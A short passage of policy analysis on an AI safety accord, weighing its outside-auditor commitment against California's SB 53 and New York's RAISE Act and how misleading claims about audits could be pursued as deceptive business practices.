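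The accord might still improve on the state laws in one respect, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside auditor. Companies that have publicly agreed to appoint one will find it awkward not to. Customers and insurers could ask to see the audit results, though the company could refuse.

The accord is somewhat more enforceable than it looks. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls, but the auditor saw only a slide presentation, a state could allege that the statement is a misleading business practice, much as California has alleged about OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes. A company that signed the accord but never claimed to have carried it out would be harder to sue.
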